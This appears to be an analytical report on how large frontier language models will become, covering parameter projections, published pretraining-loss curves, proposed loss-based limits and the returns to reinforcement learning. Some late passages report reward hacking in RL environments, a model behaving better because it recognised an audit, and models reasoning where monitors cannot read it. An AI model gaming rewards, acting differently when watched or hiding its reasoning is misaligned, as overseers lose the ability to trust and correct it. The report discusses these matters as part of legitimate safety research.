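| Model year | Power for pretraining | Training compute | Sparsity ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Most that hardware could serve at this speed |
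|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8:1 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8:1 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 30:1 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 30:1 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 30:1 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
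| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 30:1 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

Nesov expects a more modest gain in ability between 2026 and 2028 than the growth in model size suggests. Before rounding, total parameters rise about 22-fold. This combines a 2.8-fold rise in the compute-optimal number of active parameters, a factor of 2.1 from the shortage of data, and a factor of 3.75 from the change in sparsity. After allowing for sparsity and scarce data, he puts the increase in effective compute at perhaps 20-fold, and guesses that the 2028 model will surpass the 2026 one by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1. The step from 2028 to 2031 would be smaller still.

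Nesov argues that models can be this large because total parameters are cheap. Serving costs depend mostly on active parameters and on the memory that users' contexts take up, so a company can keep adding total parameters until the model no longer fits on a few racks. He sees little reason to keep the largest models much smaller than his figures once engineers have solved the technical problems. He adds that the projection holds only as long as current methods remain in use.

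Others on this side mostly argue that pretraining still yields gains, which is a weaker claim than that models will become much larger. SemiAnalysis told clients in July 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026) reports a claim that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff much the same about an earlier model. Both accounts are secondhand, and neither gives a size for Doug.

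OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the proposal, a lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such limits would make little sense if better pretraining no longer produced more capable models. Kaplan has reservations about using loss as a limit but agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

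OpenAI's own pretraining loss figures are the best public support for this view. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) uses the same data to support the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. However, some of the acceleration may come from better data and algorithms rather than larger models.

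### The projection after Anthropic's disclosure

Nesov made the projection before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. His figure for a 2026 frontier model is 13 times higher.

This casts the most doubt on Nesov's assumption about the share of capacity that goes to pretraining. At the efficiency he assumes, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in sixteen-bit arithmetic would take about 32,000 H100s three months. They would draw about 50 megawatts, or 2.5 to 5 percent of the capacity of a company with 1 to 2 gigawatts. Nesov assumed 300 megawatts, or 15 to 30 percent. The electricity may well exist, as he says, but Anthropic trained most of its models with much less of it than he assumed.

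Nesov has already lowered his projection for 2027. In a reply to backslashN, he guesses that a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will produce a model bigger than Fable, using about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of the 6 × 10²⁷ he had expected. With 8:1 sparsity, his original ratio of tokens to parameters implies about 11.5 trillion total parameters, and his newer, lower ratio implies about 16 trillion. Both are around half of the 30 trillion in the table or less.

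He hasn't published a matching revision for 2028. As an illustration, if the 2028 run also used a thirteenth of the assumed compute, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the same rules would give about 1 trillion active and 31 trillion total parameters, or 34 trillion with the adjustment for scarce data. That is between an eighth and a seventh of the original 240 trillion.

This discount is probably too large for the largest models, because Anthropic's statement may not cover the Mythos and Fable line. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov now considers possible, the corresponding discount for 2028 gives 2.6 trillion active and 79 trillion total parameters. Even with the larger discount, models would still grow tenfold in two years, from about 3 trillion total parameters for a model at the 10²⁶ limit at 8:1 to 31 trillion. Most of that increase would come from greater sparsity.

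The disclosure therefore weakens Nesov's size estimates much more than his claim that models will grow. It doesn't affect his argument that hardware will soon be able to serve far larger models, but it shows that a company can have the power and racks for a giant training run and prefer to use them for something else.

### Products that stay mid-sized

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made an early version of the case against ever-larger models in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that he compared the race for parameters to the race for processor clock speed. Chipmakers eventually hit a limit on clock speed and found other ways to make computers better. On this analogy, parameters are one input among several, and maximizing them is the wrong goal.

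That was a good forecast of OpenAI's next two years, but Altman may no longer believe it. According to 凤凰网, Google's release of Gemini 3 in late 2025 convinced him that OpenAI needed a new base model, and the company moved compute toward pretraining. If that is right, he changed course because a competitor's pretraining had succeeded.

In 2024 Erdil calculated that existing hardware could serve a scaled-up GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million output tokens, at 10 to 20 tokens per second. An hour of output at that speed would cost roughly $110 to $220, close to what a customer might pay a person. He guessed that most customers would do better to buy a smaller model, with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, and let it reason for longer. He called this speculation and advised against giving it much weight. He also expected hardware progress to favor larger models over time,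 since a larger model should gain more from a bigger budget for answering each question.

The upper end of Erdil's range, 10 trillion parameters, is the size Nesov gives for 2026, so Erdil is not predicting small models. The two disagree only about sizes above 10 trillion. No one is known to have released a model close to 100 trillion parameters, so nobody has tested Erdil's comparison.

The chip designer Reiner Pope's reasoning about serving costs implies much smaller models. StationLM's *Reiner Pope*, a summary of an interview with him, reports his rule of thumb that a lab should spend about equally on pretraining, RL and serving. From this he infers that frontier models train on 100 to 200 trillion tokens and are overtrained by a factor of 50 to 100 relative to Chinchilla. If that factor applies to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, these models have 50 to 200 billion active parameters.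 Nesov's 2026 model trains on a similar amount of data but has 1.3 trillion active parameters.

Anthropic's disclosure fits Pope's numbers fairly well. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 150 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the stated limit. But a much larger model trained on fewer tokens could use the same amount of compute, so we can't tell from the disclosure which one Anthropic built.

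People who doubted that size still mattered pointed mainly to GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster". Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 because it concentrated on RL and other post-training for a smaller model.

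Anthropic also improved its products without a noticeably better base model. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Epoch AI, however, regarded GPT-5 as an exception and thought OpenAI would probably return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

In late 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, identified the limited supply of training data as a key constraint. A year later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that labs had made models smaller because pretraining was no longer the best place to spend most of their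 compute. He also thinks that a model with about a billion parameters could eventually contain the core of reasoning ability and look up most facts elsewhere. Both interviews took place before Mythos and GPT-6 came out.

### Omdia's 5 percent

The market research firm Omdia found that frontier models' parameter counts had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported the finding in April, and BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) reported it in May.

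Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell thinks agents explain much of the change. An agent can run a search or a program instead of working everything out inside the model, which replaces expensive work on AI chips with cheaper work on ordinary processors. Omdia also sees demand for mid-sized models that coordinate other agents. This reasonably explains why a company might get by with a smaller model, but the 5 percent figure is doubtful.

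Growth of 5 percent a year adds up to only 28 percent in five years. Whether published parameter counts have grown that slowly depends on which model the comparison starts from. Gopher, one of the largest dense models of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion, an increase of about 40 percent a year. But Google's Switch Transformer, a very sparse research model, already had 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, so starting from it would show no growth.

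Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but notes that frontier labs have stopped reporting them. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If labs kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed, that growth would more than double model sizes each year. Labs evidently put much of the extra compute into more tokens and more reinforcement learning, but the flat trend can't show how much because it includes only models with published sizes.

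Outside estimates for the closed models suggest faster growth. Li's central estimate for Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion parameters, and Nesov's original figure for Mythos 5 is 10.7 trillion. TechInsights (2026), a firm that analyzes chips, gives 10 trillion for Mythos. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023, as rumored, these estimates imply growth of roughly 23 to 78 percent a year, although the bottom of Li's range would mean that models had shrunk. Omdia's figure is usable as a description of published counts, but it is weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

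### Giants that companies rarely sell

Labs could also keep building larger models while customers mostly use mid-sized ones. A lab pays once to train a large model, and can then use it as a teacher to improve every smaller model it sells. If it sells the large model, it pays the higher serving cost on every token. A lab with a very large model and limited hardware might therefore make more money by keeping the model in-house.

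This view has no single text comparable to Nesov's projection. Its supporters have mostly used it to explain particular releases, as Erdil did when he suggested that labs had distilled the leading products of 2024 from larger models. Nesov now thinks Anthropic may have done something similar with Claude Opus 4.8, improving it by training it further on the output of the Mythos 5 base model. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

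A weaker version of the argument treats scarcity as temporary. After GPT-5 came out, Nesov argued in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that OpenAI had too few of Nvidia's new 72-chip racks to serve a much larger model to all its users. He expected GPT-5 to remain the flagship until mid to late 2026, with any bigger model "heavily restricted by either price or rate limits". The timing was roughly right, since Li's recall test shows OpenAI's models becoming markedly larger with GPT-5.5 in 2026. But in this version, companies hold large models back only until the hardware arrives, and then sell them as their main products.

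Mythos is a less clear example than it first seemed of a very large model that its developer would not sell. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It cited the model's large increase in capabilities, not the cost of serving it. Two months later the company put Fable 5 on general sale, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). If Fable 5 and Mythos share a base model, as their matching losses suggest, Anthropic was soon selling a model as large as the one it had held back. It may still have larger models that it doesn't sell.

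### How Erdil's forecasts have fared

In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. The table compares four leading closed models of 2025 with GPT-4, which is rumored to have 1.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Released | Evidence on total parameters | Larger than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|
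| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion, stated by Musk | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 7 trillion, estimated by Nesov and possibly too high | Very probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 3.6 trillion, estimated by Nesov | Probably |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure; probably close to GPT-4o in size | Probably not |

On this count the forecast was probably right, since three of the four models fit it. That conclusion depends heavily on one outsider's estimates. It is also weakened by the exception, GPT-5, which Erdil had named, along with Claude 4, as an example of the next generation. Someone who counted only the models with the most users might well judge the forecast wrong.

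Erdil also gave a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release. The forecast is on track so far, but the period runs until about the first half of 2028, so it is too early to judge. Even Nesov's original figure of 10.7 trillion for Mythos 5 is only about three times his figure for Opus 4 and one and a half times his figure for GPT-4.5.

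Erdil would be wrong if a lab had a model with at least roughly 36 to 70 trillion parameters by then, depending on which of those two is the starting point. Nesov's original projection for 2028 is far above that range, the version discounted in line with Fable 5 is slightly above it, and the illustration with a thirteenth of the compute is slightly below it. Erdil's 60 percent now looks a little low, because the 2026 models seem to have used much less compute than Nesov assumed.

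### Where they disagree

Five disagreements account for most of the distance between these forecasts:

- Returns to pretraining. Nesov's sizes require labs to give a quarter or more of their capacity to one run. They will do this only if a better base model is worth more than the experiments, RL and paying customers that the same chips could support.
- Returns to RL. RL could be a substitute for size, as the Sonnet models suggest, or it could work better on a larger model.
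- Serving cost. Erdil's price for a model with 100 trillion parameters was $3,000 per million output tokens. Nesov thinks a company could charge about $165 for one with 240 trillion in 2028, on newer chips and with far greater sparsity.
- Data. Sutskever sees the limited supply as a reason that scaling will stop paying. In Nesov's calculation the same shortage makes models larger, because parameters partly make up for missing tokens.
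- Distillation. If a student can come close to its teacher on the work customers pay for, the largest models can stay unsold. If it falls well short, customers will pay for the teacher.

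## What a better base model still buys

In early 2025 many people thought pretraining was nearly exhausted. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that the big AI companies were turning to reasoning instead. Outsiders had little way to check this because labs kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own in December. Both companies' losses fell faster in 2026 than before, so pretraining has not hit a wall. This supports larger models less than it might seem to, because loss can fall without a model growing, and lower loss has improved capability by uneven amounts.

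### How to read a loss curve

A developer measures pretraining loss by giving the base model the start of a text it has not seen and checking what probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Raschka explains that the average loss over all the tokens is the log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, while a probability of one half for each would give a loss of 0.69.

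A loss can also be converted back into a probability, since e^(−loss) is the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to about 40 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to about 47 percent. The difference compounds with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model assigns the actual text about 1.6 million times as much probability.

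OpenAI's loss figures fall from about 0.99 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.313 to 0.225. The gap doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well as OpenAI's models. Kaplan warns that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). OpenAI, for example, uses a fixed sample of its own code.

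Part of the problem is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, for a total loss of 100. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second's splits it into 125, the first model's loss is 1.0 per token and the second's is 0.8, though the second model predicts no better. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for this, but the companies would still be testing on different text.

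The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so an uncorrected chart would understate the improvement between those two models.

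### The OpenAI and Anthropic curves

The table lists pretraining losses and scores on Anthropic's capability index, its version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the figures come from 机器之心, and those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are approximate. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public versions, so score comparisons within a company are more reliable than those between the two.

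| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's scale) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
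| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's loss barely moved for years and then dropped. The company gave figures for 13 models, and Cotra and Denain fitted trend lines to them for METR, leaving out the unreleased internal model. The lines fall by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this sevenfold increase in the rate of decline is a central estimate, and that the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend.

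Even the slow early decline came mostly from a single step. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08. Excluding GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models improved by less than 0.01 more over the next two years. A fit without GPT-3.5 would be almost flat before 2026 and give a larger ratio.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but says it is possible, because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. The sample is also all code, so training on more code would lower this loss without necessarily improving a model's predictions elsewhere.

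Anthropic used different data and also found a faster decline in loss in 2026, which makes it less likely that the speedup is purely an artifact. Techkoll notes that METR considers Anthropic's change less clear than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell by about 0.02 a year. From then to the best internal model in November, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. This comparison somewhat overstates the speedup because it starts with a released model and ends with an unreleased one.

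METR suggests that the difference between the companies is partly due to their earlier trends, since Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The total drops support this. OpenAI's loss fell by 16 percent between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's fell by 15 percent between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after GPT-4o, and Fable 5.2. Comparing percentages corrects for differences in the number of tokens per word, provided each company kept its tokenizer, but not for differences in data. On this rough measure, the two companies have made about the same progress in pretraining since mid-2024, and OpenAI made most of its progress in under a year.

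### What the lower loss bought

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that the many other methods labs use are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which means training a good predictor on a very large body of data. His best example is that OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw guesses from the chart's labels that one of those results came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

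But that model had also been through RL, and the table shows how much RL alone can raise scores. o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score far higher, and both beat GPT-4.5, whose loss is clearly lower. The three Sonnets show the same pattern. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

The timing of progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and finds that only OpenAI sped up in 2024, while Anthropic had a similar speedup in late 2025. The writer suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both speedups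 and that Anthropic adopted it later.

METR instead thinks help from AI probably drove much of Anthropic's recent speedup, though it cites no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). It estimates that the company's index scores have improved 1.9 times faster since that month. Whichever explanation is right, the speedup began about half a year before Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's 2026 models with a much lower loss.

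The reverse happened at OpenAI in 2026, when its models' loss fell much faster but capability indexes showed no matching change. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on December 5. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. The indexes let a model write at length, so scores can rise through better use of those tokens while the loss hardly changes. The share of OpenAI's progress that came from each source may have varied from year to year. The hypothesis appears in a lightly reviewed research note, but it fits the table well.

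A better base model still helps. The cleanest comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, since neither reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored ten points higher. At that rate, the 0.141 drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, and some of it presumably came from 19 months of progress in RL. Each unit of loss reduction therefore seems to have added at most about half as many points as GPT-4.5's result suggested, unless points become harder to gain higher up the index.

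Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are a second useful comparison because Anthropic post-trained them in the same batch. Fable 5.2 has the larger and stronger base, according to 机器之心. Its loss is 0.006 lower and its score two points higher. By contrast, Fable 5.1, which came two months after Fable 5, scored almost five points higher than it with a loss only 0.002 lower. Going by the index, a company that wanted a quick improvement in 2026 did better to keep refining a model than to sell the next larger one.

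But the index may miss some of what a larger base model adds. It combines benchmarks, so a model that became able to solve open problems in mathematics might score barely higher. Li's recall test showed a large increase in obscure knowledge at GPT-5.5, and Raschka likewise says pretraining supplies the knowledge that later training teaches a model to use. OpenAI also found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. That should save tokens but also makes the models harder to monitor.

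### Why the loss fell

More parameters, more data and better methods all lower pretraining loss. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, more parameters shrink the term A/N^α and more training tokens shrink B/D^β. Better architectures, better optimizers and cleaner data effectively reduce A and B, which lowers the loss for the same model size and number of tokens. The published curves give only the total loss, so without model sizes, token counts or training compute, outsiders can't work out how much each cause contributed. Raschka would like to see a chart of loss against training FLOP, which would help.

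The formula suggests that size alone can't explain OpenAI's drop. thezvi reads the chart as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.5 at about the level of GPT-4.5. Most of the fall, roughly 0.115, therefore came after GPT-5.5, although Li's test found the jump in size at GPT-5.5 itself. GPT-6 Astra was rumored to have 10 trillion parameters, about twice Li's estimate for GPT-5.5.

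Hoffmann's group found α to be about 0.34, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the term A/N^α by about a fifth. For that cut to lower the loss by 0.115, the term would have to make up more than 60 percent of GPT-5.5's loss. In Hoffmann's fit, it made up about 4 percent of Chinchilla's. This is only a rough check, because the exponent comes from dense models trained on different text and the sizes of both models are uncertain. But even with a tenfold increase in parameters, the term would have to be about a quarter of the loss. Most of the drop must have come from better methods, more data or more suitable data.

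OpenAI's recent history may explain how this happened so quickly. gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw infers that OpenAI applied those two years of ordinary progress together, then used computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for several larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for this.

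gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It also fits the similar percentage declines at OpenAI and Anthropic since mid-2024. If it is right, OpenAI's models probably did grow in 2026, but much of the steep slope is catching up, and a company can't apply the same two years of delayed research twice. Extending a line of 0.156 a year into 2027 would then be a mistake.

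Anthropic's models provide better evidence that loss can fall without growth. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a loss of 0.243, lower than the 0.250 of Mythos Preview from five months earlier. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of either model, but if Fable 5.2 is the same size as Mythos Preview, as Nesov implies by grouping the two lines, then Opus 5.5 is smaller than Mythos Preview and still predicts text better. Nesov also thinks that Fable 5.2 may be Fable 5.0 with more training. In that case, almost a third of the total decline in loss across Anthropic's models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came without adding parameters.

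According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithms have improved so fast that they account for most of the recent growth in capability, which makes total training compute a much worse guide to a model's strength than its loss. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train supports him, since a company that relied mainly on scale would have needed far more compute.

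Better algorithms don't determine how large models will be. A lab that can reach the same loss with a third of the compute can train a smaller model of the same quality or use its original compute budget to train a better one. More efficient training can also justify a larger run, because each FLOP is more useful. The curves give labs a reason to keep spending on pretraining, which Nesov's projection requires, but they don't support the further assumption that the spending will go mainly into parameters.

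### Limits on pretraining

Labs could also agree to limit pretraining. Pachocki proposes common limits based partly on loss, and one milestone he suggests for moving past a limit is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In a passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

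In that range, a model's typical probability for the correct token is one half. At the pace METR measured for 2026, a released OpenAI model would reach the range five to six months after GPT-6.2 Astra. At the earlier pace, it would take about three to four years. OpenAI's best internal model is already more than a third of the way from GPT-6.2 Astra to the middle of the range. Pachocki has not proposed the range itself as a limit, and several OpenAI researchers responded to criticism by saying the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

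A fixed limit on loss would restrict model size more tightly every year. If new methods let a lab reach the limit with a third of the compute, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same, the compute-optimal model at the limit would be about 40 percent smaller. Under a limit on compute, the same improvement would produce a stronger model and would not change the permitted size.

Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining loss would fail. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which is more capable, and labs could easily evade it. Among his examples, 机器之心 lists changing how the learning rate is lowered at the end of training, adding a second training objective, and leaving the test data in a format the model isn't used to. Each would worsen the reported loss without hurting the product customers pay for. To make a model look worse on a broad capability index, a lab would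 have to weaken its product or lie.

Zach Stein-Perlman raises similar objections in a reply to Davidmanheim and would prefer caps on compute. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit covering only pretraining is not enough but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

Kaplan's remaining objection, which bears most directly on model size, is that if a limit stopped labs from improving their base models, they would turn to smaller, cheaper ones and apply much heavier RL. They might also move some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Labs would then favor mid-sized models partly because of the rule, whatever the technical merits of larger ones.

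He also thinks this would be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for RL, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. In Anthropic's automated audits for misaligned behavior, four models from the same batch had lower (better) scores as the base got larger: Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit.

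OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that stronger base models will do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it. Kaplan concedes that both companies have evidence for this. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning somewhat harder to follow, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. A lab that accepts Kaplan's view has both a safety and a commercial reason to build larger base models.

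Kaplan would track four measures instead of setting a single limit: loss, capability after all training, a model's ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A cap on capability after all training would be more neutral about model size, because a lab could reach it with a large base model and light RL or a small base model and heavy RL. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety improvements.

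Anthropic has on its own delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", as Amodei confirmed on November 30 (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

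The delay affects only that model's pretraining, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Nesov still expects the January run to produce a larger model than Fable, and new chips and better methods from the extra six weeks could make it stronger than it would have been in November.

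## Whether reinforcement learning pays more on a larger model

Labs can improve a model by pretraining a larger base or by doing more reinforcement learning (RL) on their existing one, and both use the same chips. Growing RL budgets are a reason to build larger models if RL works much better on them, and a reason not to if smaller models can catch up with more RL. Researchers have tested this mostly on models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The larger models usually end up better after RL, but it is less clear that they are worth the extra compute.

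### One step of RL

RL is easiest to run on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. In a typical setup, described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model gets 48 math problems in each step and writes 16 solutions to each problem. A checker scores the solutions, and the training program subtracts the problem's average score from each solution's score. It then adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write the solutions that scored above the average and less likely to write those that scored below it.

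If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, none of them beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting a mixture is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 30% | 99.7% |
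| 99% | 15% |

A larger model succeeds more often on hard problems, but each of its attempts costs more, roughly in proportion to its active parameters. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a larger one solves it once in a hundred. The larger model then gets a useful mixture about nine times as often, so it is the better buy if it has less than nine times as many active parameters. On a problem that the small model already solves 30 percent of the time, nearly every group of attempts is useful for both models, and the small one produces them more cheaply. (This assumes that the two write equally long solutions.)

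The case for returning to larger models is that reinforcement learning runs out of problems that a smaller model can sometimes solve. The model soon masters these, and Khatri and colleagues stop using a problem once the model gets it right at least 90 percent of the time. The remaining problems are increasingly ones the model almost never solves, so more attempts mostly produce more failures. A stronger base model would succeed on some of them.

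Reinforcement learning may not yield more on a larger model if most useful training takes place on problems of medium difficulty, because a smaller model can make many more attempts at them on the same budget. Researchers can also test new training methods faster on a smaller model.

### The same RL budget at different sizes

Khatri and colleagues compared a dense model with 8 billion parameters to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. They describe the success rate R after RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

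R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The smaller, dense model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours and Scout for 50,000. Scout had a much higher performance ceiling and outperformed the dense model using a sixth as much RL compute. Scout does about twice as much arithmetic per token, so if GPU-hours are roughly proportional to arithmetic, it needed only about a thirteenth as many RL tokens to pass the dense model.

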